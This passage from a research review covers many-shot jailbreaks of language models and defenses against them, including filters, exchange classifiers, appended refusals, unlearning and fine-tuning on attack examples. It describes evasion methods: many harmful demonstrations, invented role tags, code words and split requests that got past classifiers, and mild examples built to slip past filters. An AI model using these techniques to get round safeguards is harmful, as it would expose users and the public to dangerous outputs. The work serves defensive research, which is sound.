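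The effect also varied by model. It was smaller in Grok 4.1, and a small initial test found none in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. In Gemini, misaligned answers fell from about 41% with two financial examples to 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The Gemini test used only one set of examples, so the number of examples may not have caused the drop. But many-shot jailbreaks usually get stronger with more examples, so this effect can't be used as a proxy for them.

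The demonstrations here also show an assistant giving harmful advice to someone with an innocent question, whereas those in a many-shot attack with misuse requests show it helping someone who asks for something harmful. An assistant of the latter kind might be polite, competent and indifferent to the consequences. A researcher who looked only for hostility could miss this change of persona, so it would be better to ask the model about its values and what it would refuse to do.

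The insult attack would need new demonstrations before it could distinguish a learned task from a changed persona. In the samples from Anil and colleagues, the assistant mostly insults the user instead of answering, so an attacked model that failed to give the train times could still be following the demonstrated rule. If the demonstrations combined insults with correct answers, careless or false information would be stronger evidence of a changed persona.

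### Interventions on the task vector and the persona

A researcher could test the task account on the model's internals by extracting a vector from many-shot prompts and removing it just before the model replies. If the attack still worked, the task account could still be right, because the vector might have missed part of the task. Li and colleagues found that the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples provided on two counting tasks, and that models rely on more distributed representations in tasks that involve keeping track of several things. Writing a long answer to a harmful request may be more like these tasks than like naming a word's opposite.

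Even if removing the vector stopped the attack, the vector might contain more than the task. A vector averaged over harmful answers could also include a change in persona or a weaker tendency to refuse. Researchers could check this by adding the vector to a new conversation and seeing whether it changes the model's tone and stated values as well as its compliance.

The researcher would also have to distinguish compliance from copying the format. Dai and Patel started each demonstrated answer with a fixed phrase. Some models copied the phrase while refusing the request, and others complied without copying it. A vector that makes a model copy the format of the demonstrations might therefore have little to do with the jailbreak.

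To test the persona account, the researcher would find a direction that tracks character, such as the Assistant Axis, and keep the model's position on it where it was before the demonstrations. Bigelow and colleagues did something similar when they steered models against personas. But they applied a fixed correction, and the behavior they measured was the persona itself, so they couldn't see whether a model would keep complying with harmful requests while its character stayed the same.

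Measuring the persona during an attack wouldn't be enough. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models (2026)* reports that successful jailbreaks that fit an evil persona strongly activated an "evil" direction in models fine-tuned to have that persona, while direct malicious instructions that failed left the activation near its baseline. But these measurements came from the models' responses, and a harmful answer might activate the direction whatever caused the model to write it. Measuring before the reply starts would avoid this problem but still wouldn't show that the persona caused the compliance.

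Liu and colleagues found a direction in GPT-OSS-20B that reliably tracked prompts combining harmful content with an instruction to continue the pattern. Subtracting it reduced misaligned answers from 20.3% to between 12.5% and 18.8%, but the result was negative because random directions had effects of similar size. A direction can track a behavior without controlling it, so if an attack survived an attempt to hold the persona fixed, the researcher might have chosen the wrong direction.

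### Doubts about persona explanations

Some researchers doubt that a new persona explains emergent misalignment, even when fine-tuning causes it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that a model generalizes from its harmful training data to similar prompts. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the model gave less evil answers to prompts that were further away, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. If the model had switched to an evil persona altogether, distance should have mattered much less.

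The direction associated with misalignment also depended on the training data. In a version of OLMo-3.1-32B trained on bad medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a version trained on insecure code from the same medical-advice model raised the rate to 15.3%. A developer who relied on a single "evil" direction could therefore make some models more misaligned.

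Their doubts don't apply directly to jailbreaks. When they put eight demonstrations of evil answers in the prompt, they no longer found the negative correlation with distance, and they grouped these demonstrations with instructions to adopt an evil persona. The lack of correlation is only weak evidence for the persona account of examples in a prompt, because they appear to have measured distance from the fine-tuning data, not from the eight demonstrations. A many-shot version of the test should measure how far each harmful request is from the demonstrations in the prompt.

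### When a persona is also a task

A model might represent a persona in the same way as a task. "Answer as this character would" maps an input to an output, just as "give the opposite" does. If a prompt contained fifty questions answered by a pirate, Todd and colleagues' method might well produce a vector that makes the model talk like a pirate. Calling it a task vector or a persona vector would then be largely a matter of wording.

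Some behavioral evidence suggests that a learned task and a changed persona overlap. In the financial experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model gave misaligned answers 69% of the time when the prompt described a misaligned persona without examples, and 66% of the time when it contained harmful documents and an instruction to imitate them. The model may have reached the same internal state in both cases, although similar behavior doesn't prove it.

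Removing the task vector and holding the persona fixed could both stop the attack if the task and the persona share a representation, or if one representation leads to the other. The interventions would distinguish the two accounts only if one worked and the other failed. Even then, the researcher would need to show that the failed intervention had removed the task vector or held the persona fixed as intended.

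Behavioral tests would still be useful because they measure how far the change spreads. If it affects only the model's answers to harmful requests, a developer can concentrate on those. If it also affects the model's values and care for the user, the model's answer to an innocent medical question later in the same conversation may be unsafe too.

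## Filtering, cleaning or adding to the prompt

A developer can counter harmful examples before the model replies, without changing its weights, even if it's unclear whether the examples teach a task or shift the model's persona. A filter removes the examples from the prompt or rewrites them. Other defenses leave them in place and add something to counteract them, such as a warning or an example of a refusal.

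### How a filter works

A filter for many-shot prompts would work roughly as follows:

1. A program splits the incoming text into exchanges, each with a request and an answer.
2. A classifier, usually a smaller language model trained on labeled examples, estimates how likely each exchange is to be harmful.
3. If the estimate is above a threshold, the program deletes the exchange, replaces the harmful answer with a refusal, or rejects the whole prompt.
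4. The model receives whatever remains, along with the final request.

The first step is easier in a chat application than in a programming interface (API). Anil and colleagues note that the basic attack needs an API because products such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert invented turns into the conversation history. An attacker there would have to paste the whole dialogue into one message, and the program could treat all of it as the user's text. API customers write the assistant's turns themselves, often for good reasons.

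The program also can't rely on the usual speaker labels to find the exchanges, because the attack by Anil and colleagues worked at least as well with swapped or different labels, and in translation. A filter therefore has to recognize an exchange by its content, in any language. A lighter cleaning method removes only the speaker labels.

Rewriting harmful demonstrations as refusals could protect better than deleting them. If a filter deletes nine demonstrations in ten, the attacker only has to send ten times as many. Suppose a filter instead turns a share r of the N harmful answers into refusals, and each refusal cancels one harmful demonstration, as in the formula of Bigelow and colleagues. The evidence for the unwanted behavior is then γ(1 − 2r)N^(1−α). If r is more than half, the evidence is negative, and a longer prompt makes the model less likely to comply. But Dai and Patel showed that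 simple cancellation fails in some models, and there appear to be few published tests of filters that edit individual demonstrations.

A perplexity filter is a cruder method that flags text to which a language model assigns too low a probability, whether or not the text is harmful. In experiments by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, it lowered the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 63.5% to 56.5%. The drop is about as small as one would expect, since hundreds of fluent questions and answers are not improbable text. The method is better suited to attacks that use strings of odd characters.

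### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's move from checking the prompt and the reply separately to checking them together. The earlier system had one classifier that read the prompt and another that read only the reply. Attackers got past the first by scattering a harmful request across computer code and asking the model to reassemble it. They got past the second by having the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents. Such a reply looks harmless when read without the prompt.

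An exchange classifier reads the prompt first, then reads the reply in batches alongside the prompt as the model writes it. Unlike a check on single examples, which looks for a harmful answer among the two hundred in the prompt, it can also stop the model's own answer to the final request. It can do this even if every demonstration has reached the model, and whether the model complied because it learned a rule from them or because they shifted its persona.

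Anthropic compared the systems by having people design attacks to break them. Each attack had to work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, about half the rate per query.

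With only 15 vulnerabilities in total, the difference could be luck. If the two systems were equally weak and the vulnerabilities were independent, the exchange classifier would still have 2 or fewer of them about a quarter of the time. An exchange system that uses less compute had nearly the same rate, 5 in 569,000 queries, which makes the improvement more believable.

The system that uses less computing power is a cascade. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which decides whether to block. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't make the final decision. This cascade and other engineering improvements cut the computing power needed by a factor of 5.4. Experts outside the main testing program still found attacks that worked on all the questions, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

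In the latest version, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model already computes, so it adds almost no compute. The second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. The system uses about 40 times less compute than the first exchange classifier and flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no single attack drew answers to all eight questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

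These figures cover every kind of attack the testers tried, so they don't give a success rate for many-shot prompts. The classifiers also screen only for information about weapons, so they would not flag an assistant that insulted a user who asked about train times.

### What the filter has to catch

The success of a filter that removed every demonstration would not be evidence for either the task account or the persona account, because a model can't learn a rule or infer a hostile speaker from examples it never receives.

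If the examples in a prompt teach the model a task, the filter has to catch examples that demonstrate that task. An attacker who wants answers about weapons, for instance, would need examples in which the assistant answers requests it should refuse, and a classifier can recognize many of those one at a time. If the examples shift the model's persona, the filter also has to catch examples that suggest a bad character, even if each is harmless on its own.

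Such examples can be mild, like the yes-or-no personality questions used by Anil and colleagues. Nobody could do damage with one of these answers. The attack needed about 128 of them, and a classifier that looks for weapons instructions would let them all through. A single rude reply about boiling an egg might also pass as a joke.

It matters to a defender whether these examples would also make the model help with a weapon. The persona account suggests they could, if the character they imply would help. A simple task account predicts they wouldn't, because no demonstration shows the assistant granting a harmful request. Discriminatory demonstrations did not draw out help with deception, which is mildly reassuring for a developer who checks examples one at a time, but that result covers only one topic and one old model.

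An attacker could also make up for using mild examples by including more of them. In the earlier invented case, if mild examples carried half as much evidence as blatant ones, the attacker would need four times as many, and the prompt might still fit in the context window.

A classifier that reads the whole prompt could in principle detect the pattern. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of what to allow and block, and a developer could write one about the assistant's character. The classifier would have to distinguish an attack from a novelist's dialogue featuring a villain, so it might block some honest users.

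Removing harmful examples may not be enough, because Kim and colleagues found that a long prompt can weaken refusals even when it contains only harmless exchanges or dummy text.

### Adding warnings and refusals

Anil and colleagues tested two defenses that add text to Claude 2.0's prompt. For In-Context Defense, they recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions and placed these exchanges before the attack. For Cautionary Warning Defense, they put warnings before and after the attack. In the opening paragraph, they told the model that the next question might be a trick to make it act against its core values and that it could refuse, but that the question might also be harmless. In the closing line, they reminded it to reply only if this didn't conflict with its principles.

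Without a defense, the attack with 205 demonstrations succeeded on 61% of requests about deception. The refusals reduced this to 54% and the warnings to 2%. The pattern was similar for shorter attacks, down to 8 demonstrations. The researchers considered adding more refusals for longer attacks, but thought a defense that must grow with the attack was impractical. They didn't measure how the warnings affect ordinary requests.

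In the experiment that produced the fall from 61% to 2%, all 205 demonstrations stayed in the prompt, with warnings before and after them. In the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anil and colleagues attribute the fall to a technique that involves "classification and modification" of the prompt, which could give the impression that a filter produced the result.

The warnings sound like a defense against a changed persona because they appeal to the model's values, but they also include a rule to consider the intent of a question and refuse if necessary. A better test would compare two warnings in the same position, one that only describes the assistant's character and one that only gives a rule for handling requests. The position should be the same because the last warning comes just before the reply, whereas the 20 refusals come before the whole attack.

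Choosing the refusals to suit the prompt seems to make them more effective. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) store 50,000 harmful requests with safe responses. A retrieval model converts each incoming prompt into a vector, finds the stored requests with the most similar vectors, and places a few of them, with their safe responses, before the prompt. Developers can add examples of a new jailbreak to the store without retraining the model. For two of the three new jailbreaks tested, adding 8 to 16 examples was enough for the system to retrieve the right kind of example nearly every time.

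The researchers tested this on an attack with 50 harmful demonstrations. Averaged over three small open models, the success rate was 45.4% without a defense, 20.3% with a fixed set of refusals and 7.4% with retrieved ones. Retrieval reduced the rate to 0.5% in Llama-3.1-8B but only to 14.0% in Qwen2.5-7B. Average scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed, although Llama's score on a programming test fell from 61.6% to 57.3%. The general-knowledge test took 81 seconds with four retrieved examples and 49 seconds without the defense.

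If refusals of similar requests do work better, that slightly favors the task account, because similarity should matter more if the model is learning how to treat a particular kind of request. On a simple persona account, refusing to help with fraud shows the assistant's character just as well as refusing to help with a weapon. But the retrieved examples also came with written instructions to answer safely and ethically, so their similarity to the request may explain only part of the difference.

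*Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* reports that adding eight harmless examples to prompts that contained no attack lowered scores on standard benchmarks in every model tested. It recommends adding them selectively rather than to every prompt, so the developer needs some way to recognize suspicious prompts, as with a filter. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) combines the two approaches by first analyzing the prompt and then adding a structured safety report to the model's context.

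### One refusal after the request

SafeEnd, the defense that Chen, Zhang and colleagues propose, adds one fixed exchange to the end of every prompt, whether or not the prompt contains an attack. In the exchange, a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines. In a many-shot attack, this refusal comes after the harmful demonstrations and the attacker's request, immediately before the model's reply.

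The table gives the success rates of many-shot attacks on two sets of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The last column averages the model's scores on seven tests of ordinary ability, including mathematics, science and long documents. The tests use different scales, so the averages are useful only for comparing a model with and without the defense.

| Model | HarmBench: before → after | AdvBench: before → after | Ordinary ability: before → after |
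|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% → 4.2% | 74.8% → 4.5% | 33.9 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% → 3.5% | 43.5% → 3.8% | 41.3 → 41.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% → 4.5% | 10.1% → 4.3% | 60.1 → 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% → 4.2% | 10.2% → 4.0% | 61.2 → 60.9 |

The number of demonstrations behind these success rates is uncertain. The paper labels them as results for 32 demonstrations, but elsewhere it gives the same 63.5% for Llama at 64. The 39.5% for Qwen appears to be the result for 256 demonstrations.

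SafeEnd adds only about 0.05 seconds to a reply and seldom makes the models refuse innocent requests. On one set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama refused 9.2% with the defense and 9.0% without it. The attack success rate stayed low in prompts with 32 to 256 demonstrations. If the refusal only delayed the crossover, the rate should eventually rise with more demonstrations, but 256 may be too few to show this. Without the defense, the attack succeeded against Llama most often at 64 demonstrations.

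The refusal's position affected how well it worked. When the researchers put the same refusal at the start of Llama's prompt, the attack succeeded on 58.0% of HarmBench requests, compared with 42.5% with the refusal in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. This may also explain why the 20 refusals at the start of Claude's prompt did so little. But position can't be the whole explanation, because the retrieved refusals came before the attack and still worked well.

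With SafeEnd, the success rate of two attacks that build up over several turns also fell to zero on all four models. Such uniform results need replication, especially since an automated classifier judged the replies. A reply that ignored the attacker's request and discussed security guidelines would count as safe. An attacker who knew about the fixed refusal could also word the request so that the model disregards what follows. Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave tests with more adaptive attackers to future work.

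### Does implicit fine-tuning explain the result?

The idea for SafeEnd came from the drift in the model's representation of a harmful request. Chen, Zhang and colleagues first gave Llama and Qwen harmful and benign prompts without demonstrations, and found that the two directions along which the hidden states varied most mostly separated the harmful prompts from the benign ones. They then placed the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations and recorded the hidden state at the last token. With one demonstration, the hidden state was in the harmful region. It moved steadily as they added more, and with 16 it was entirely on the benign side.

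They interpret this drift as implicit fine-tuning on the harmful answers. Their approximation is:

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) · Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇L_i

Z(x) is the model's activations for the request x, and ΔZ(x) is how far they move. L_i is the model's error in predicting the answer in demonstration i, η is the size of the training step, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The sum runs over all N demonstrations. On this view, a refusal acts as a training step in the opposite direction, moving the request back toward the harmful region, where the model refuses it.

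The derivation is weaker than it looks. It defines the activations after N demonstrations as those a small training step would produce, then shows that such a step moves the activations in this direction, which would be true of any smooth model. The claim that demonstrations act like training therefore has to come from earlier theory, in which text in the context has the same effect as a temporary change to a layer's weights. The paper's version of that theory applies to any text and doesn't establish that the change matches the one from harmful fine-tuning.

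The formula also keeps only the first-order term, so it is most reliable for small shifts, but the observed drift is large enough to move the request from one region to the other. Because the formula divides by N, it averages over the demonstrations, so a hundred similar examples would move the activations no further than ten unless η also grew. As written, the formula therefore doesn't explain why longer attacks are stronger.

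SafeEnd's results are hard to fit to the theory. The theory sums the evidence, so order shouldn't matter, and a refusal at the start should help as much as one at the end. Bigelow and colleagues' formula has a similar problem. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, adding one refusal to 64 harmful demonstrations would reduce the evidence only from 8 to about 7.8, wherever the refusal is placed.

A more basic problem with the idea that the refusal moves the request back is that, in models such as Llama and Qwen, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. An example placed after the request therefore can't change the request's representation. It can only affect what the model computes later, including the reply. The model may give more weight to the most recent assistant turn, or treat it as a reminder to refuse. SafeEnd could work well for either reason, even if the theory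 that inspired it is wrong.

The drift might instead support the third account of many-shot jailbreaks, in which the model stops recognizing the request as harmful. The model may also still detect the harm but no longer tend to refuse. The directions that separate harmful from benign prompts could track the tendency to refuse as well as the detection of harm, because without demonstrations the models generally refused the harmful prompts and answered the benign ones.

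The drift doesn't reliably predict what the model will do. Qwen's representations were entirely on the benign side after 16 demonstrations, but the attack succeeded only 22% of the time even with 32. Some of the movement may come from the length or format of the prompt. Researchers could check this by repeating the measurement with harmless demonstrations of the same length.

Asking a harmless question at the end of an attack would help to test the third account. The tests of ordinary ability used SafeEnd without harmful demonstrations, so they don't show whether the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after an attack. If the model answered a question about train times but refused one about a weapon after 64 harmful demonstrations and the final refusal, it would still have the information it needs to recognize harm. If it refused both, it might only be copying the last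 refusal.

If many-shot prompts make harmful requests look benign in the activations, they might also cause misses by the linear probe that Anthropic's latest classifiers run on those activations. The probe screens every exchange first, so any exchange it missed would never reach the second stage. But it keeps running as the model writes, so it could still detect harm in the reply. Developers could test whether many-shot prompts weaken the probe by measuring how often it misses the same harmful exchange as they add demonstrations before it.

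## Unlearning harmful mappings and training on attack examples

Filters and warnings have to work on every prompt. A developer can instead train the model once, before any attack, to be less affected by harmful demonstrations. The training can target harmful knowledge, such as how to culture a pathogen. It can also target the mapping from a harmful request to a compliant answer, which a model could lose while keeping the knowledge. A third target is the tendency to follow demonstrations, which every many-shot attack relies on, including attacks that elicit insults.

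Unlearning means removing knowledge or a behavior from a trained model. Researchers first developed unlearning methods to honor requests to delete personal data. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) observes that they have usually defined the target as a set of training examples or a class. A behavior such as compliance is harder to define because no list of examples covers every form of it.

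### Removing the knowledge

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, study representation misdirection, which scrambles what a model computes when it reads about a hazardous topic. The method needs a forget set of texts on such topics and a retain set of ordinary text. During training, it compares the model with a frozen copy of the original and minimizes:

w_f · E‖h(x_f) − h₀(x_f) − c·v‖² + w_r · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

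Here h is the hidden state at one chosen layer, h₀ is the same state in the frozen copy, and x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets. The first term pushes the hidden states for hazardous text a distance c along a fixed direction v. The second term keeps the hidden states for ordinary text where they were. The weights w_f and w_r balance the two terms. If v is random, the later layers receive noise whenever the topic is hazardous.

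With a random direction, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, fell from 54.4% to 25.6% on questions about dangerous biology and cybersecurity. Guessing on a four-option test would give about 25%. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%.

This defense doesn't depend on either account of many-shot jailbreaks. The demonstrations might still make the model try to help with a weapon, whether by teaching it a rule or by changing its persona, but it would have little useful information to give. The method can't stop the model from insulting someone who asks about train times, because insults don't require dangerous knowledge.

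*UnUnlearning* (2024) objects more generally that a prompt can supply the knowledge that training removed. The model can then behave as though the knowledge had never been removed, so content filters would still be needed even if unlearning were perfect. The objection is weaker for many-shot attacks than for some other uses, since an attacker who lacks the facts can't write them into the demonstrations. It is stronger when the model can search the web or read documents, because the context may then contain facts that the attacker never had.

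The choice of v can also change the model's general traits. When Dang and colleagues used a direction associated with truthfulness, Zephyr's accuracy on questions that invite common falsehoods rose from 39.0% to 44.9%. When they trained the model to remove that direction instead, accuracy fell to 26.1%. With a direction for positive sentiment, Zephyr labeled 44.9% of negative reviews as positive, up from 13.3%. They chose these directions to produce such effects, and a random direction changed much less. Still, training on a forget set that contained only biology and cybersecurity texts changed how the model answered questions on other subjects.

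### Removing the mapping to a compliant answer

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, start from the observation that jailbreak prompts look very different from one another, while the harmful answers they produce look much alike. It may therefore be easier to train against the answers than to recognize every prompt. Their method, Safe Unlearning, used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer y_h and a refusal y_s. The part of the loss that does the unlearning is:

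L_h = −E[log σ(−β · log(P(y_h | x) / P₀(y_h | x)))]

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the harmful answer to request x, and P₀ is the same probability in the original model. β is a positive constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely than it was originally. The slope of the loss with respect to r = log(P/P₀) is β·σ(βr), which starts at β/2 and approaches zero as r falls, so the training weakens once an answer has become very improbable. Two more terms raise the probability of the refusals and of good answers in 1,000 harmless dialogues.

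Gradient ascent, an older method that trains a model to predict unwanted answers less well, doesn't ease off in this way. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that had been trained to cheat by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the hint still turned right answers into the planted wrong ones 44.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, the rate fell to 0.6% because the model had nearly stopped answering, and it got only 0.7% of the hinted questions right.

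Safe Unlearning did much better. Zhang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The table compares it with training on the refusals alone.

| Attack | No defense | Refusals alone | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten jailbreak prompts | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0.8% |
| Optimized strings of characters (GCG) | 73% | 68% | 4% |
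| Automatically rewritten requests (PAIR) | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| Answer begun with a compliant phrase | 87% | 88% | 0% |

The undefended model is Meta's released model after Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the harmless dialogues, which may have weakened its safety training. This fine-tuning doesn't explain the gap between the last two columns, since both of those models were also trained on the dialogues.

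Llama seems to have unlearned the mapping "answer the question asked" for harmful requests while keeping it for harmless ones. Ordinary help depends on the same mapping, so a model that unlearned it everywhere would be useless. Unlearning cut the probability that Llama's answer to an unseen request about sabotaging a high-security laboratory would begin with "Here" from 23% to less than one in ten billion. For a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability stayed at 93%. The model also gave detailed answers to 97% of harmless questions on subjects close to the unlearned ones, such as how a city's water supply works.

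Under this condition, the models also refused more questions that sound dangerous but aren't. Llama's refusal rate on these questions rose from 4.0% to 29.6%, while Mistral-7B's rose only from 2.8% to 7.2%. Circuit Breaker, a related method that trains the hidden states for harmful answers to become unlike the original ones, gave Llama similar protection with a refusal rate of only 5.2%. The extra refusals aren't inevitable, but a developer would have to check for them.

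The method worked best on answers with fairly fixed content, such as the steps for building a bomb. It worked less well on requests for a misleading article, which a model can write in many different ways. Zhang and colleagues also found failures involving bias and hate, where the harm may not depend on explicit knowledge. Insults and answers to personality questions seem closer to these cases. To defend against the insult attack, a developer would also need new training pairs, because the request is harmless and only the reply is bad.

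The main tests didn't include many-shot prompts, and neither did those in *SafeLLM* (2025), another method that unlearns harmful outputs. The closest attack in the table begins the assistant's answer with a compliant phrase. As in a many-shot prompt, the attacker writes some of the assistant's words, but only a few.

The objection in *UnUnlearning* is stronger here than against the removal of knowledge, because an attacker who doesn't know how to make a weapon can still show the model an assistant that complies. On the task account, two hundred such examples would supply the mapping that the training removed. If unlearning acts only on the prior, and the fall in the probability of "Here" measures its strength, the log odds would fall by about 24. In the earlier invented example, that would delay the crossover from 36 demonstrations to about 880. Only a test with many demonstrations could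 show whether unlearning also reduces the weight of each one.

On the third account, demonstrations make a harmful request look benign to the model, which suggests another way the defense could fail. If the model withholds harmful answers only when it represents the request as harmful, changing that representation could bring those answers back. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Other jailbreaks they tested also moved the request's representation a long way, and unlearning still worked, perhaps because the representations of the harmful answers remained in a distinct region.

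### When a narrow change spreads

Safe Unlearning trained on 100 requests and also worked on 100 others. This kind of generalization can also do harm. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) used a similar loss in the opposite direction, making models unlearn their refusals in a single domain, as a developer might for a cybersecurity tool that has to discuss attacks. It then measured refusals in six other domains.

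Unlearning refusals on public safety cut Mistral-7B's refusal rate in that domain from 94% to 37%. It also cut refusals from 67% to 10% on cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% on questions about religious bias. Qwen-2.5-7B showed the same pattern, with refusals on cybersecurity falling from 93% to 13%. Unlearning refusals on cybersecurity had narrower effects. In Mistral, refusals on public safety fell from 94% to 64%, and those on bias hardly changed.

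Adding refusals from the affected domains to the training data undid some of the damage. In Mistral, the refusal rate on cybersecurity rose to 69.5%, slightly above the original rate, but the rate on bias recovered only to 56.5%.

These results could mean that the two accounts overlap. The training taught the model to map a certain kind of request to a refusal, but the effect spread as if it had changed something more general, such as how cautious the assistant is. If a model stores its mappings and its persona in overlapping ways, a developer can't change one and assume the other stays fixed. The wide protection from Safe Unlearning might likewise come partly from a more cautious persona.

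However, the spread was uneven, whereas one would expect it to be uniform if the model had simply become a different character. It was wider for safety, whose internal representation overlapped more with those of the other domains, than for cybersecurity. Before training, Mistral's representation of safety was similar to those of all the other domains, while its representation of cybersecurity was close mainly to that of safety. This pattern would also be expected if the model had learned a task rule that extends to similar inputs.

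Mushtaq and colleagues describe the effect as emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weaker refusal and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures, and notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training generalizes so broadly. A model that refuses less may be as honest and considerate as before, so evidence of a persona change would have to come from its answers to harmless questions.

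### Training on the attack itself

If demonstrations can bring back whatever a model unlearned, a developer might do better to change how the model responds to demonstrations. The direct way is to train the model on many-shot attacks, each followed by the answer the assistant should give.

Anil and colleagues tried training on attack examples after finding that ordinary safety training raised the intercept of the power law without reducing its exponent. They fine-tuned a model on prompts with up to 10 demonstrations. The demonstrated questions, the demonstrated answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, giving eight combinations, but the final answer was always harmless. They then tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations.

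The outcome was the same as before. Harmful answers became less likely without demonstrations, but adding harmful demonstrations still raised their probability about as fast as it had before the training. Harmless demonstrations stopped having any effect on harmless answers, because the model already gave such answers by default.

Reinforcement learning did no better. The team started with a smaller version of Claude 2.0 that had not yet had reinforcement learning. They added attacks with up to 10 demonstrations to the training mix and used a scoring model to penalize harmful replies. Again, only the intercept rose. Raising the share of attacks to as much as half the mix made no qualitative difference, and neither kind of training noticeably raised K, the floor of the curve. Anil and colleagues concluded that a lasting defense would have to lower the exponent or raise K, but they did not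 rule out that a different kind of fine-tuning might do this.

### A result that points the other way

Ackerman and Panickssery report such a success in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations in which the assistant answered harmful requests or insulted the user. Each attack ended with the assistant refusing the last request or replying politely. They computed the loss only on this final answer, so the model was never trained to predict the bad replies before it.

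The other examples, included to protect the model's ordinary abilities, were everyday and scientific conversations and a few puzzles in which the model had to continue a number sequence from examples in the prompt.

The training also covered a way around a second defense. A company that hosts a model can strip user input of role tags, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. An attacker can respond by making up new tags and putting the whole invented dialogue in a single user message. Ackerman and Panickssery wrote half of their training attacks in this form, with randomly chosen fake tags.

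The table shows the share of replies that one judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate. The attacks had 48 demonstrations, except for 28 on the third set of requests. The model had trained on other examples from the first set and from the insults, but not on the second and third sets.

| Test | Original model | Original, tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, tags stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
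| Harmful requests, set 1 | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures, except that it accepted 46% of the original model's replies to insult attacks with stripped tags. Stripping the tags was enough by itself on harmful requests, so only the insults needed the fine-tuning.

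Fine-tuning also changed the slope. In the original model, insulting answers became steadily more likely with each doubling of the number of demonstrations. After fine-tuning, adding demonstrations no longer made them more likely. On the second set of harmful requests, the slope reversed, so further demonstrations made a harmful answer slightly less likely. On the first set, harmful answers still became more likely with more demonstrations, but the increase was slower. That trend still implied that the defense would eventually fail.

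Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the fine-tuned model would start giving harmful answers on the first set at about 256 demonstrations, or roughly 32,000 tokens. The estimate is rough because the slope is so shallow that a small error moves the point of failure by hundreds of demonstrations. They considered such a prompt too long for the model, whose context window they give as 8,192 tokens. But Meta built Llama 3.1 to accept about 128,000 tokens, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the same model with up to 256 demonstrations, so the prediction could be tested.

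The fine-tuning did little damage to the abilities tested. In the test of in-context learning, the model saw up to 64 examples, each pairing a string of 16 ones and zeros with a matching string of "evens" and "odds", and got no instructions. The fine-tuned model picked up the pattern as well as the original did. Its average score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, was 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference well within chance. It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous than the original did.

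The differences appeared in long, harmless conversations, where the judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons. On conversations from a public chat site, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original's reply 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%. The fine-tuned model wrote fewer lists and explained less. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

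### Why the two results differ

Ackerman and Panickssery think their slope flattened because they trained on attacks with fake tags. They write that without these examples, the fine-tuned model didn't generalize beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model trained on dozens of made-up tags can't rely on the exact format to recognize an attack.

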